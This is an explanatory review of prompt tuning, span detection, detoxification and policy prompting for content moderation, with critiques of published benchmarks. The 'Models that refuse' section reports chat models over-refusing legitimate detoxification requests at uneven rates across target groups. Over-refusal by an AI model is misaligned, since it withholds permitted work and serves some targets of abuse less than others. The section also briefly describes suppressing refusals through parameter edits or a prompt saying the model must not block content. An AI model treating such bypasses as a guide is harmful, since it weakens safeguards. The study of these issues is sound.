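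Li and Liang (2021) had proposed a related method in *Prefix-Tuning* a few months earlier. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Prompt tuning in the strict sense adds trained vectors only at the input to the first layer. Prefix tuning uses the same training objective but adds vectors at every layer, and the real tokens that follow can draw on them as if they were earlier text.

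Prefix tuning adjusts more numbers, so it can steer the model more strongly, but it is harder to train. Li and Liang found that adjusting the prefix directly was unstable, so they trained a smaller grid of numbers together with a large auxiliary network that turned the grid into the prefix. After training, they discarded the grid and the network and kept the prefix. It was about 0.1% of the size of the model, or some 250,000 numbers for a task in which GPT-2 turned data tables into sentences.

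Like written prompts, both methods are sensitive to details of how they are set up. Lester and colleagues tested T5 on eight English comprehension tasks and found that small versions did much better when the soft prompt started as the embeddings of the label words rather than as random numbers. Prompt length also mattered. These differences mostly disappeared in the largest version, with 11 billion parameters, which was also the only size at which prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), a survey of prompting methods, notes that prefix tuning is also sensitive to starting values when there is little training data.

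### Why nobody can read a soft prompt

Real words have embeddings in a space with 1,024 dimensions, and a trained vector can end up anywhere between them. To see what their soft prompts had learned, Lester and colleagues looked up the real words closest to each vector. The words closest to a single vector were often related, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally". Prompts trained on a set of yes-or-no questions, about a fifth of them on nature and science, were close to many words such as "science" and "technology". But the closest words, read in order, didn't form anything like an instruction.

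In *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still describe soft prompts as vectors that people can't interpret directly. They treat the vectors as a cloud of points and measure how its shape changes during training. On a set of maths problems, one measure of shape had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy. Such measures may help engineers train better soft prompts, but they don't show what instructions a given prompt contains.

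This is a drawback for a moderation team. If a written instruction makes a model flag too many jokes, someone can find the sentence responsible and change it. With a soft prompt, the team has to collect labelled jokes and train again. The team also can't show the prompt to a user who asks which rule they broke.

### A test on five datasets

He and colleagues ran the main early test of soft prompts for toxicity classification. They used five datasets, each half toxic:

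- HateXplain has posts from Twitter and Gab.
- USElectionHate20 has tweets about the 2020 US election.
- HateCheck has short sentences written to probe hate-speech classifiers.
- SBIC has posts from Reddit, Twitter and extremist forums.
- MHS has comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit.

The training sets ranged from 586 posts for USElectionHate20 to 93,346 for SBIC. For each dataset, the researchers trained soft prompts for two sizes of GPT-2 and three sizes of T5, following the method of Lester and colleagues. (For span detection and rewriting, they used prefix tuning.)

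They compared the results with Perspective API, counting a post as toxic if it scored above 0.5. Perspective gives separate scores for attributes such as toxicity and severe toxicity, and they used the score that did best on each dataset. In an appendix, they replaced 0.5 with the best cut-off for each dataset. The figures below are F1 scores, and the average for the best cut-offs is calculated from the five in the appendix.

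| Dataset | Perspective, cut-off 0.5 | Perspective, best cut-off | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large | T5-small | T5-base | T5-large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HateXplain | 0.703 | 0.714 | 0.016 | 0.731 | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.637 |
| USElectionHate20 | 0.506 | 0.762 | 0.709 | 0.741 | 0.673 | 0.833 | 0.660 |
| HateCheck | 0.784 | 0.790 | 0.758 | 0.892 | 0.860 | 0.841 | 0.946 |
| SBIC | 0.669 | 0.782 | 0.721 | 0.854 | 0.820 | 0.844 | 0.841 |
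| MHS | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.711 | 0.758 | 0.762 | 0.775 | 0.776 |
| Average | 0.690 | 0.768 | 0.583 | 0.795 | 0.766 | 0.805 | 0.772 |

T5-base averaged 0.805, compared with 0.690 for Perspective. Two classifiers from the Detoxify project scored lower than both, at 0.633 and 0.620. On MHS, however, Perspective did slightly better than every soft prompt.

GPT-2 medium labeled almost every post in HateXplain harmless and caught less than 1% of the toxic ones. He et al. don't explain why. This may reflect the fragility that smaller models showed in the original prompt-tuning experiments. A bigger model wasn't always better, since T5-large did much worse than T5-base on two of the datasets.

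### Was it a fair contest?

Much of Perspective's deficit comes from its cut-off of 0.5. On the election tweets, 88% of the posts it flagged were toxic, but it flagged only 36% of the toxic posts, which suggests the cut-off was too strict. With the best cut-off for each dataset, its average rises to 0.768, and T5-base's lead shrinks from 0.115 to less than 0.04. This may slightly overstate Perspective's performance if the researchers picked the cut-offs using the test posts. Still, a platform with enough labels to train a soft prompt also has enough to choose a cut-off.

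The soft prompts also had a larger advantage because, unlike Perspective, they learned from posts labelled under the same definition as the test posts. He et al. present this as a strength of the method, and it is one for a platform with its own standard. But any classifier trained on those labels would have had the same help, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gain is due to prompt tuning.

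Separating the two would require fine-tuning the same models on the same posts. The researchers report one such test for classification, using T5-small on the election tweets. Prompt tuning reached 71.2% accuracy within 6 minutes, while full fine-tuning got no higher than 61.9% in 100 minutes. The dataset has only 118 test posts, so the gap amounts to 11 tweets. It also has only 586 training posts, and fine-tuning tends to overfit when examples are scarce. The result is therefore weak evidence about SBIC, which has about 160 times as much training data.

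Prompt tuning easily beat hand-written prompts, but these were a very weak baseline. The researchers asked each of five models whether the text contained "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language", using the question template of Schick and colleagues. Average accuracy was between 49% and 54% for all five, so none did much better than random guessing. Average F1 was 0.63 for T5-large and between 0.11 and 0.17 for the others. T5-large's higher F1 doesn't show that it classified much better, because a program that flags every post in a half-toxic dataset has an F1 of 0.67, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. T5-large was close to doing this on HateXplain, where it flagged 99% of the toxic posts and only half of its flags were right. The other models flagged very little.

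These models were also poor at following instructions. The instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 would have been a more serious competitor.

Many of the sentences in HateCheck come from templates that insert the names of different groups into the same wording. He and colleagues split the dataset at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. If a template produced seven sentences and one landed in the test set, the chance that none of the other six landed in the training set is about 0.2⁶, or 1 in 16,000. A soft prompt could therefore score well by learning the templates, without learning much about hate speech elsewhere.

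The researchers don't report checking for such near-copies. Keeping all the sentences from a template on the same side of the split would show whether they affected the result. Until someone tests this, T5-large's 0.946 on HateCheck, the highest score in the table, is also the least trustworthy. T5-base still outscores Perspective when HateCheck is left out, averaging 0.796 over the other four datasets, compared with 0.762 for Perspective with its best cut-offs.

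### Fewer labels, other datasets and misspelled slurs

He and colleagues repeated the T5 experiments with only 500 training posts per dataset, leaving out the election tweets. T5-base averaged 0.760, compared with 0.798 for the same four datasets with full training data. The loss is small given that 500 posts are about 0.5% of SBIC's training set. The 0.760 average is a little above Perspective's at the usual cut-off (0.737) and a little below Perspective's at its best cut-offs (0.769).

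The small-data runs were also erratic. T5-base did better on HateCheck with 500 posts (0.897) than with all 1,998 (0.841), while T5-large dropped from 0.946 to 0.654. Differences of a few hundredths between models in this study probably don't mean much.

A soft prompt trained on one dataset usually did badly on another. The researchers tried all 20 combinations with T5-base:

| Tested on | Trained on HateXplain | Trained on USElectionHate20 | Trained on HateCheck | Trained on SBIC | Trained on MHS |
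| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HateXplain | – | 0.650 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 0.694 |
| USElectionHate20 | 0.488 | – | 0.297 | 0.404 | 0.581 |
| HateCheck | 0.373 | 0.472 | – | 0.646 | 0.610 |
| SBIC | 0.419 | 0.485 | 0.534 | – | 0.518 |
| MHS | 0.688 | 0.733 | 0.579 | 0.655 | – |

The 20 scores run from 0.297 to 0.733, and 17 of them are below the 0.67 that a program would get by flagging everything, though the researchers describe some of the transfers as successful. Accuracy, which is harder to inflate by flagging everything, averaged about 60%.

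He et al. suggest that prompts trained on MHS transferred best because MHS covers many kinds of abuse, from insults to threats of violence. The size of the training set seems to have mattered less, since prompts trained on the larger SBIC dataset did no better than prompts trained on 586 election tweets.

This is disappointing because there was some reason to expect soft prompts to work well on new datasets. A frozen model can't memorise the quirks of a training set as easily as a fine-tuned one. Lester and colleagues trained question-answering systems on Wikipedia passages and tested them on six other sources. Prompt tuning beat full fine-tuning on four of the six, by 12.5 points on school textbooks but by about a point or less on the other three. Fine-tuned models might have done even worse in He and colleagues' transfer test, which didn't include them, but no training method can make up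 for a difference in how two datasets define toxicity.

T5-small correctly flagged 98 of 100 toxic HateCheck posts, and it still flagged 97 after the researchers disguised the toxic words by repeating letters or inserting spaces. This result is less encouraging than it looks. HateCheck already contains spellings such as "tr4sh", so the soft prompt had probably seen similar tricks in training. More importantly, every post was toxic, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100. On the full HateCheck test set, about a fifth of T5-small's flags were wrong. A better test would have included harmless posts with odd spellings.

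T5-base disagreed with the labels on 20 of the 118 election tweets, and the researchers read all 20. They attributed ten of the disagreements to wrong labels, two to disguised swear words and one to insulting hashtags. The other seven had other causes, and they note that the model had trouble with implicit toxicity. They didn't check the tweets where the model and the label agreed, so they would have missed any wrong label that the model reproduced.

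### Eighty examples and a much larger model

The models in that study all had fewer than a billion parameters. Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone*, used an 11-billion-parameter T5 and Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM. Their soft prompts were ten virtual tokens long for most tasks, and they varied the number of training examples from 10 to 2,000.

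One dataset consists of offensive sentences that crowdworkers wrote to evade an existing classifier. A BERT model fine-tuned on 24,000 examples had an F1 of 0.67 on this dataset, as did PaLM 62B with a handful of examples in its prompt. PaLM's F1 rose to 0.77 with a soft prompt trained on 80 examples, and to 0.91 with one trained on 2,000. The 11-billion-parameter T5 also reached 0.91 with 2,000 examples, but only 0.18 with 80.

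A very large model can learn a useful soft prompt from very few labeled examples. The improvement over few-shot prompting depends on the task. On offensive sentences that crowdworkers wrote without trying to fool a classifier, PaLM 62B scored 0.87 with a soft prompt trained on 80 examples and 0.89 with a few-shot prompt.

Mozes and colleagues also tested seven labels for news comments, including "hostile", "sarcastic" and "condescending". Here they measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen comment with the label scores higher than one without it, so that 0.5 is chance. Averaged over the seven labels, the results were:

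- 0.77 for PaLM 62B with a few-shot prompt
- 0.78 with a soft prompt trained on 80 examples
- 0.85 with a soft prompt trained on 2,000 examples
- 0.76 for a BERT model fine-tuned on the full training set, which had tens of thousands of comments

With 80 examples, prompt tuning was hardly better than putting a dozen examples in the prompt. It was clearly better when there were more labeled examples than a prompt could hold. That limit was low in 2023, and even 80 examples wouldn't fit in the prompts of these two models. Many later models accept far longer inputs, though extra examples don't always help them.

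The figure of 80 also excludes the labelled examples used to choose the best version of each soft prompt. For the offensive sentences and the news comments, the researchers tested each prompt on 500 of these examples after every round of training. A small forum that copied the method would need them too, or would have to accept a less reliable result.

### LoRA and the Roman Urdu comparison

A team that can train a soft prompt can usually also use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers called weight matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product it adds to the original:

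*W*′ = *W* + *s* · *BA*

Here *s* is a fixed scaling factor. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, *B* is 4,096 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 4,096, so training sets 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many as *W* contains. Afterwards, engineers can add the scaled product of *B* and *A* to *W*, so the model runs as fast as before. A soft prompt, by contrast, makes every input longer, and *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to fine-tuning methods that train few parameters, lists the extra computation as one of its drawbacks.

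*Beyond Fine-Tuning* (Zubair, Asif and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on a dataset of 72,771 Roman Urdu comments, 18% of them toxic. Roman Urdu is Urdu written in Latin letters, without a standard spelling. The LoRA results come from earlier work, which *Hate Speech Classification in Roman Urdu* (Zubair, 2025) describes in more detail.

| Model | Method | Labelled examples | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
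| GPT-3.5 | Instruction only | None | 0.670 |
| GPT-3.5 | Instruction and examples | 10 per prompt | 0.857 |
| Multilingual BERT | Written template with soft tokens | 128 | 0.685 |
| Multilingual BERT | LoRA | About 43,700 | 0.820 |
| Mistral 7B | LoRA | About 43,700 | 0.939 |

The paper's detailed results don't support two of the three scores in its abstract. The abstract reports 0.67 for few-shot prompting, but in the detailed results GPT-3.5 scored 0.67 without examples. The abstract also reports 0.87 for the mixed prompt (the template with soft tokens), which would put prompt tuning close behind LoRA at about 0.93, but the mixed prompt never scored above 0.685 in the detailed results.

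Even the detailed results don't show how the methods rank. The best LoRA score came from a model with 7 billion parameters, while the researchers tried soft tokens only on multilingual BERT, which has 110 million. Comparing only the two BERT results removes the difference in model size, but LoRA still had about 340 times as many training examples. The soft tokens themselves added almost nothing, since a template made only of ordinary words scored 0.681 with the same 128 examples.

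The few-shot result is also flawed, because Zubair and colleagues took the ten examples for each prompt from the same batch of 100 comments that GPT-3.5 was about to classify. Each prompt therefore contained the correct labels for ten of those comments. Five of the ten were toxic, and a batch has about 18 toxic comments on average.

A rough calculation suggests that this doesn't explain most of the improvement. If GPT-3.5 got all ten right, its accuracy on the other 90 comments would be about 90% instead of the reported 91%, and its F1 would be about 0.82 instead of 0.857, still far above 0.67. The examples probably helped, but the published score is too high.

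### Where prompt tuning stands in 2026

Prompt tuning still works, but the case for using it for moderating content is weaker than it was in 2021. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* reports that it becomes comparable to full fine-tuning at about 10 billion parameters. A team with a smaller model and a few thousand labelled posts would probably do better to start with LoRA or full fine-tuning. Gnadt and colleagues, for example, got good results by fine-tuning a small Gemma model on German tweets. This recommendation is a judgement, because none of the studies above compared a soft prompt with LoRA on the same model and the same toxic posts.

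Results from written instructions have improved even more. He and colleagues could reasonably treat hand-written prompts as the weak alternative because GPT-2 and the smaller T5 models barely followed them. Current models follow instructions well enough that a team can often get a usable classifier without training anything.

Soft prompts still suit an organisation that runs its own large model and serves many communities with different standards. One frozen model can process comments from all of them in the same batch, using a different soft prompt for each community. Lester and colleagues calculate that a prompt of five virtual tokens for an 11-billion-parameter T5 contains only 20,480 numbers.

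Users of closed models often can't use prompt tuning. Training a soft prompt requires tracing the loss back through the model's layers, and using one requires feeding in vectors that don't correspond to words. A service that only accepts and returns text allows neither. Unless the vendor offers to run the training, its customers can only use written prompts or any fine-tuning service it sells. A soft prompt is also specific to the model it was trained on, so if the vendor replaces that model, the customer has to train a new prompt.

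## Can prompted models find the toxic words in a text and rewrite it?

When a comment is labeled only as "toxic", language models can try to find the offending words for the moderator and rephrase the comment for a writer who wants to keep it online.

### Finding toxic words by leaving them out

Most earlier systems for toxic span detection label each word in a comment as toxic or not. He et al. instead treated the task as text generation, using prefix tuning to train a prompt that makes a frozen T5 copy a comment without its toxic words. Given "keep hiring imbeciles like this jerk", the model should write "keep hiring like this". A matching program then compares the two versions and marks the missing words as the toxic span.

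They scored the results by character. "Imbeciles" has 9 characters and "jerk" has 4, so the correct spans contain 13. If the model finds only "imbeciles", the scores are:

- Precision: 9/9 = 1
- Recall: 9/13 = 0.69
- F1: 2 × 1 × 0.69 / (1 + 0.69) = 0.82

A model that marked everything from "imbeciles" to "jerk" would catch all 13 toxic characters and 11 harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.70. If a comment has no toxic span, the model scores 1 if it marks nothing and 0 otherwise. The final score is the average over all comments.

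The researchers used about 10,000 English comments in which three to seven raters had highlighted the toxic parts. They compared their prompts with a BiLSTM (an older type of neural network), BERT, and SPAN-BERT (a BERT variant designed to represent stretches of text).

| Method | F1 | Training time in seconds | Passes through the training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiLSTM | 0.566 | 94 | 100 |
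| BERT | 0.629 | 1,828 | 100 |
| SPAN-BERT | 0.640 | 3,334 | 100 |
| Prefix tuning, T5-small | 0.571 | 175 | 5 |
| Prefix tuning, T5-base | 0.615 | 363 | 5 |
| Prefix tuning, T5-large | 0.643 | 838 | 5 |

T5-large and SPAN-BERT scored almost the same. Prefix tuning T5-large took a quarter as long as training SPAN-BERT, but only because it made far fewer passes. A single pass took about 168 seconds for T5-large and 33 for SPAN-BERT. SPAN-BERT may have come close to its final score long before the hundredth pass, but He and colleagues don't report its earlier scores. Their comparison with full fine-tuning is fairer because both methods made the same number of passes. T5-large reached 0.628 when they fine-tuned the whole model, so training only the prefix did not reduce accuracy.

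Disguised words were a bigger problem in span detection than in classification. When the researchers altered the toxic words in 100 posts with the same repeated letters and extra spaces, the model found the same spans as before in 57 posts and better ones in 5, but missed some or all of the toxic text in the other 38. They attribute this to the lack of disguised words in the training data. Span detection is also harder because the model has to find every insult, whereas recognising one can be enough to classify a post correctly.

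### When the labels are wrong

He and colleagues also read 100 comments on which the model's spans differed from the raters' spans. They attributed 47 of these differences to errors in the raters' labels. Sometimes the raters had highlighted harmless words along with toxic ones, and sometimes they had marked "stupid" but missed "idiots" in the same comment.

The method itself caused at least part of the problem in the other 53 cases. In 17 cases the model repeated the comment unchanged, mostly when the comment was short or only slightly toxic. In another 12 the model deleted the right words, but the matching program marked extra characters, such as the quotation marks around an insult.

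The figure of 47 suggests that no system could score close to 1 on this dataset, though it is probably a little high because the researchers were judging their own system. It doesn't mean that the method is better than SPAN-BERT, which was scored against the same faulty labels.

People often disagree about where toxicity begins and ends in a sentence. For *Something Just Like TRuST*, three trained students highlighted toxic spans, and their agreement was 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They could mark individual words or the entire sentence. In a third of the toxic examples they marked the entire sentence, so removing the span would leave no text.

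The same study tested whether larger models could find the spans from a written instruction. SpanBERT, fine-tuned on the students' labels, had an F1 of 0.70. OpenAI's GPT-4o came fairly close at 0.65, but Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.53 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 only 0.33. (These scores count words, so they aren't comparable with the 0.643 above.)

GPT-4o found 79% of the toxic words, but only 55% of the words it marked were toxic. Of the words Claude marked, 66% were toxic, but it found fewer than half of the toxic words. GPT-4o's mistakes are probably less harmful for a moderator who wants a quick visual guide, because ignoring an extra highlighted word is easier than noticing a missing one.

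Adding examples to the prompt helped with toxic span detection more than with classification. The examples were labelled comments chosen for their similarity to the new one. A single example improved span detection for both Llama models, while Claude needed at least two. For classification, only GPT-4o benefited, and it needed three. Asking the models to reason step by step raised Llama 70B's span detection score from 0.33 to 0.54 but lowered GPT-4o's from 0.65 to 0.59. None of the prompted models outperformed SpanBERT.

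Most models did much better when the correct answer was the whole sentence. Their average scores therefore overstate how well they can pick out a few toxic words, which is the main purpose of a span detector. These models all date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

### Rewriting as translation

Detoxification resembles machine translation, with toxic text as the source language and neutral text as the target. Each training example pairs a toxic sentence with a human-written neutral version. The best-known English collection, ParaDetox, has 11,939 toxic sentences. He et al. used 9,551 for prefix tuning and 2,388 for testing.

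A good rewrite is no longer toxic, still means the same thing and reads naturally. He and colleagues measured toxicity with Perspective API. For meaning, they measured the similarity between the embeddings of the original and the rewrite, where identical texts score 1. For fluency, they used perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the words, so lower is better.

| Version of the ParaDetox test sentences | Average toxicity | Share above 0.7 | Similarity to original | Perplexity |
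| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic originals | 0.775 | 77.8% | 1.000 | 331 |
| Human rewrites | 0.166 | 0.0% | 0.828 | 394 |
| DetoxBART | 0.180 | 1.3% | 0.862 | 438 |
| Prefix tuning, T5-large | 0.213 | 3.7% | 0.916 | 405 |

DetoxBART, a model other researchers had fine-tuned on ParaDetox, removed slightly more toxicity than the prefix-tuned T5-large, but T5-large stayed closer to the original wording. He and colleagues describe this as a trade-off and count both systems as successful.

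A high similarity score can mean that a rewrite preserves the writer's point, or just that it changes very little. In the similarity column, the human rewrites score lowest, and a system that returned every insult untouched would score a perfect 1. Perplexity has a similar flaw, since the toxic originals score as more fluent than the human rewrites.

The amount of training data made a large difference. On a smaller collection with 886 training pairs, T5-base lowered average toxicity from 0.755 to 0.408. When the researchers instead trained its prefix on ParaDetox and tested it on the smaller collection, the average fell to 0.251.

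Of the 2,388 ParaDetox rewrites by T5-large, 88 still had a toxicity score above 0.7. The researchers sorted them by cause:

- In 52 cases the model had copied the sentence without changing it.
- In 27 the model had removed some of the toxicity, but the sentence still had implicitly toxic content. For example, "someone should give this idiot a slap on the head" lost the word "idiot" but kept the slap.
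- In 6 the human rewriter had left the sentence unchanged too. One of these said that anyone who holds a knife against the police deserves to be shot.
- In 1 the rewrite was arguably better than the human one, and in 1 the model had deleted nearly everything except "wtf".

These categories add up to 87, so one case is unaccounted for. The list also covers only rewrites that stayed toxic, so it would not include a polite rewrite that changed the original's meaning.

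### The shared tasks of 2024 and 2025

*Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2024) describes a shared task, in which research teams compete on a test set published by the organisers. It covered nine languages, including English and Amharic. The organisers gave each rewrite three scores between 0 and 1 and multiplied them. A classifier estimated how non-toxic the rewrite was, an embedding model compared its meaning with the original, and a third measure counted how many short character sequences it shared with a human rewrite. A rewrite with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 would get about 0.65 overall.

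The organisers then paid crowdworkers to judge 100 rewrites per language from each of 17 entries, and the ranking changed considerably.

| System | Automatic score, all languages | Human score, all languages | Automatic score, English | Human score, English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human rewrites | 0.608 | 0.851 | 0.711 | 0.885 |
| Fine-tuned mT0-XL | 0.523 | 0.741 | 0.602 | 0.832 |
| Llama 3 70B with ten examples | 0.431 | 0.774 | 0.522 | 0.864 |
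| Kimi with examples | 0.316 | 0.654 | 0.408 | 0.907 |
| Deleting words on a list | 0.302 | 0.560 | 0.447 | 0.470 |

The fine-tuned mT0-XL, a multilingual relative of T5, got the highest automatic score. The crowdworkers preferred the entry from a team that prompted Llama 3, though that team used a fine-tuned mT0-XL for Amharic. Another team prompted Kimi, a Chinese chatbot, with examples. Its English rewrites got a lower automatic score than those of a program that deletes listed swear words, but the crowdworkers rated them higher than any other entry's and higher than the human rewrites.

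One likely reason is that the automatic score rewarded overlap with one human rewrite, so a different but equally good wording lost points. The organisers also note that some teams tuned their systems to the published measures. The winning mT0-XL team, for example, generated several candidates and used the non-toxicity and similarity models to choose among them.

Prompting didn't succeed in every language. An entry that had GPT-3.5 write three versions and choose the best scored 0.858 with the English judges but only 0.146 with the Amharic ones. Deleting listed words scored 0.629 in Amharic.

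In *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*, Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025) extended the task to fifteen languages and replaced the character count with a measure designed for machine translation. In the nine original languages, GPT-4 with only an instruction averaged 0.637, compared with 0.675 for a fine-tuned mT0-XL and 0.854 for the human rewrites. The organisers concluded that simple prompting isn't enough. More elaborate prompting did work for one team, which gave a DeepSeek model examples, asked it to reason, had it write several versions and selected one automatically. Its score of 0.685 practically tied with that of the winner, a fine-tuned Gemma 3 model.

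Returning every toxic sentence unchanged scored 0.475, so these numbers are weaker than they look. In Amharic, GPT-4 scored 0.412, below the 0.461 for leaving the sentences unchanged.

The 2025 organisers used a fine-tuned Llama model as a second judge in place of crowdworkers. It scored the DeepSeek entry above the human rewrites in English, Spanish, Russian and Ukrainian. These scores are weaker evidence than the human scores from 2024. The organisers chose the Llama model because it agreed with people better than the alternatives did on toxicity and meaning for most languages, but every model they tried judged fluency poorly.

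### Newer models in Tatar

Tatar, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia, was one of the hardest languages in the 2025 task. In *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages*, Alimova, Monogov and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the task's 600 Tatar sentences and on 701 new ones. They gave each commercial model detailed instructions and four examples. Their own system, Tatoxa, is an mT0-XL model that they fine-tuned on Russian pairs machine-translated into Tatar. The non-toxicity and similarity scores below are for the 2025 sentences.

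| System | Non-toxicity | Similarity | Joint score, 2025 sentences | Joint score, new sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human rewrites | 1.000 | 0.936 | 0.825 | 0.854 |
| Tatoxa | 0.982 | 0.859 | 0.695 | 0.680 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.928 | 0.830 | 0.636 | 0.653 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.804 | 0.895 | 0.604 | 0.589 |
| Deleting words on a list | 0.777 | 0.896 | 0.579 | 0.585 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.904 | 0.770 | 0.562 | 0.660 |
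| GPT-5 Chat | 0.900 | 0.734 | 0.539 | 0.642 |

On the 2025 sentences, Claude and GPT-5 scored lower than the word list. They removed more of the toxicity but changed too much of the other text, perhaps because they knew little Tatar slang. But they did clearly better than the list on the new sentences, so their ranking depends heavily on the test set.

Tatoxa's lead is also hard to interpret. For each sentence, Tatoxa generates 180 candidate rewrites and picks the best using a toxicity classifier and an embedding model. The joint score uses the same kind of classifier and the same embedding model. The paper describes no such selection for models that were only prompted, so some of the gap may come from picking rewrites that score well with these particular models. Human ratings of the outputs would show whether it does, but the comparison includes none.

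### Models that refuse

A model can also refuse to rewrite a toxic post. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a model may mistake a rewrite request for one because it includes the hateful text.

Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, used a one-sentence prompt to ask nine models to detoxify posts from three English datasets while keeping the original meaning. Refusal rates ranged from about 3% to 32%, depending on the model and the dataset. Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, refused 3.7% of the posts in ParaDetox and 32.5% of those in HateXplain, whose posts mention ethnic, religious and other groups much more often.

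These rates include partial refusals, where the model rewrites the post but adds a lecture about respectful language. Counting these as refusals is reasonable for a platform that wants to publish the output, but it makes outright refusal look more common than it was. The models were also small or fairly old, and some of them might have refused less often with a longer prompt.

Refusals were more common for some subjects than others. The share of posts about nationality was 1.63 times as high among the refused posts as in the full datasets. The ratio was 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideologies, but only 0.81 for gender and sex. Toxicity may explain part of this pattern, since the refused posts were generally more toxic than average. Whatever the cause, a platform that used such a model would help some targets of abuse less than others.

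Im and colleagues translated HateXplain posts into Chinese, had GPT-4o mini detoxify them and translated the results back into English. Refusals fell from 11.78% to 1.09%, but they suspect that the models refuse less in Chinese because they are worse at recognising unsafe Chinese text. The reported toxicity figures describe the posts that the model still refused, so they don't measure the quality of the rewrites.

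Other researchers have tried to prevent refusals directly. The team that used Llama 3 in the 2024 shared task changed the model's parameters to suppress refusals, so its entry wasn't pure prompting. The Tatar prompt began with the statement that the model was a safety system and must not block the content.

Refusals can also distort an evaluation. "I can't help with that" contains no toxicity, so a check for toxicity alone would count it as a perfect rewrite. Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *SynthDetoxM*, where they used nine open models to write training pairs in four languages. They removed refusals with a separate classifier, then ranked the remaining rewrites by non-toxicity multiplied by similarity to the original. This product is low both for refusals, which differ from the original, and for unchanged copies, which are still toxic.

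### What a polite version leaves out, and what it leaves in

Some toxic sentences, such as the complaint about a "chicken crap excuse", have a point that survives without the rude words, but others don't. One of the Russian examples in *SynthDetoxM* says, roughly, "I'm a man and you are shit". The model rewrote it as "I'm a man, and you are wrong", although the original writer never said that the other person was wrong about anything.

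A hostile claim creates the opposite problem. Suppose someone writes that the "filthy parasites" from a certain country should all be thrown out. A faithful rewrite would drop the insult and say that people from that country should all leave, but it would still call for expelling people because of where they come from. The demand itself is hostile, so the model can't soften it without changing the meaning.

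The shared tasks mostly left out such cases. The 2024 organisers limited their task to vulgar or profane language and excluded hateful texts that directly insult people or groups. Annotators could also skip sentences they couldn't rewrite. For the 2025 task, a Japanese annotator went through 3,488 possibly toxic sentences to get 600 usable pairs, and most of the rejected ones were toxic from beginning to end. To prepare the French data, the organisers used a Llama model to discard sentences it classified as impossible to detoxify, which removed about half of the most toxic ones. The published scores are therefore weak evidence of how well models rewrite the posts a platform would most want to change.

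Even a successful rewrite can weaken the emotion in a text. Another model compared the French human rewrites with the originals and classified 24% of them as less emotionally intense. A moderator may want this, but someone who is furious about an injustice may regard the fury as part of the message. It therefore seems safer to suggest a rewrite to the author than to publish it in the author's name.

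Automatic scoring can hide these losses. A toxicity classifier that reacts mainly to rude words will give a low score to politely worded hostility, so a system can score well by removing the rude words and leaving the hostility. If the system also uses a classifier to choose among candidate rewrites, it will tend to pick ones whose toxicity that classifier misses. Evaluating with a different classifier helps only if it catches toxicity that the first one misses. Perspective will also be unavailable for scoring new rewrites after the service shuts down at the end of 2026.

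Human judges can notice a threat or a slur that a classifier misses, but their ratings depend on the question they are asked. In 2024, Dementieva and colleagues showed crowdworkers the original and the rewrite and asked which was more offensive. A rewrite got full marks for detoxification if they chose the original, so removing one swear word from a hateful sentence could be enough to get full marks.

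## Can a model enforce a platform's written policy?

A platform that bans only profanity would allow a hateful sentence once the swear word is removed, while one that bans hostility towards groups would still take it down. If the prompt includes the platform's policy, the model can apply those rules instead of a general idea of toxicity.

### What goes into the prompt

A policy prompt contains the rules, definitions of their terms, any exceptions, and the post. The model returns a label, often with the number of the rule and a short reason. A programming forum might write this one:

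- Task: Decide whether the post breaks rule 4. Answer 1 or 0, name the clause, and explain in one sentence.
- Rule 4: No personal attacks.
- Definition: A personal attack insults a person, not their work or opinions.
- Clause 4a, banned: Insulting another member, directly or by implication.
- Clause 4b, allowed: Swearing at a thing, or joking at your own expense.
- Post: "What idiot wrote this code? Oh. Me, last March."

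The right answer is 0, under clause 4b, because the writer is insulting himself. A general toxicity classifier might well flag the post for the word "idiot".

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends much the same layout, plus four to six short borderline examples. It advises writers to avoid vague words such as "usually" and to state which rule applies when two conflict. Early tests suggested an ideal length of 400 to 600 tokens, very roughly 300 to 450 words, although the model can handle about 10,000 tokens. Putting several policies in one prompt slightly reduces accuracy.

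A stated reason helps a moderator check a decision, but it isn't a reliable record of how the model made that decision. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on the same model warns that the model's reasoning can contain invented material that doesn't reflect the policy in the prompt.

### From GPT-4 to purpose-built models

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a way to write policies with a model's help. Experts draft a rule and label a small set of posts. GPT-4 then labels the same posts from the written rule, without seeing the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasons, look for ambiguous wording and rewrite the rule, repeating the process until they are satisfied. OpenAI said the method cut the time needed for a policy change from months to hours. According to Semafor, OpenAI found that GPT-4 did better than lightly trained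 moderators and worse than experienced ones.

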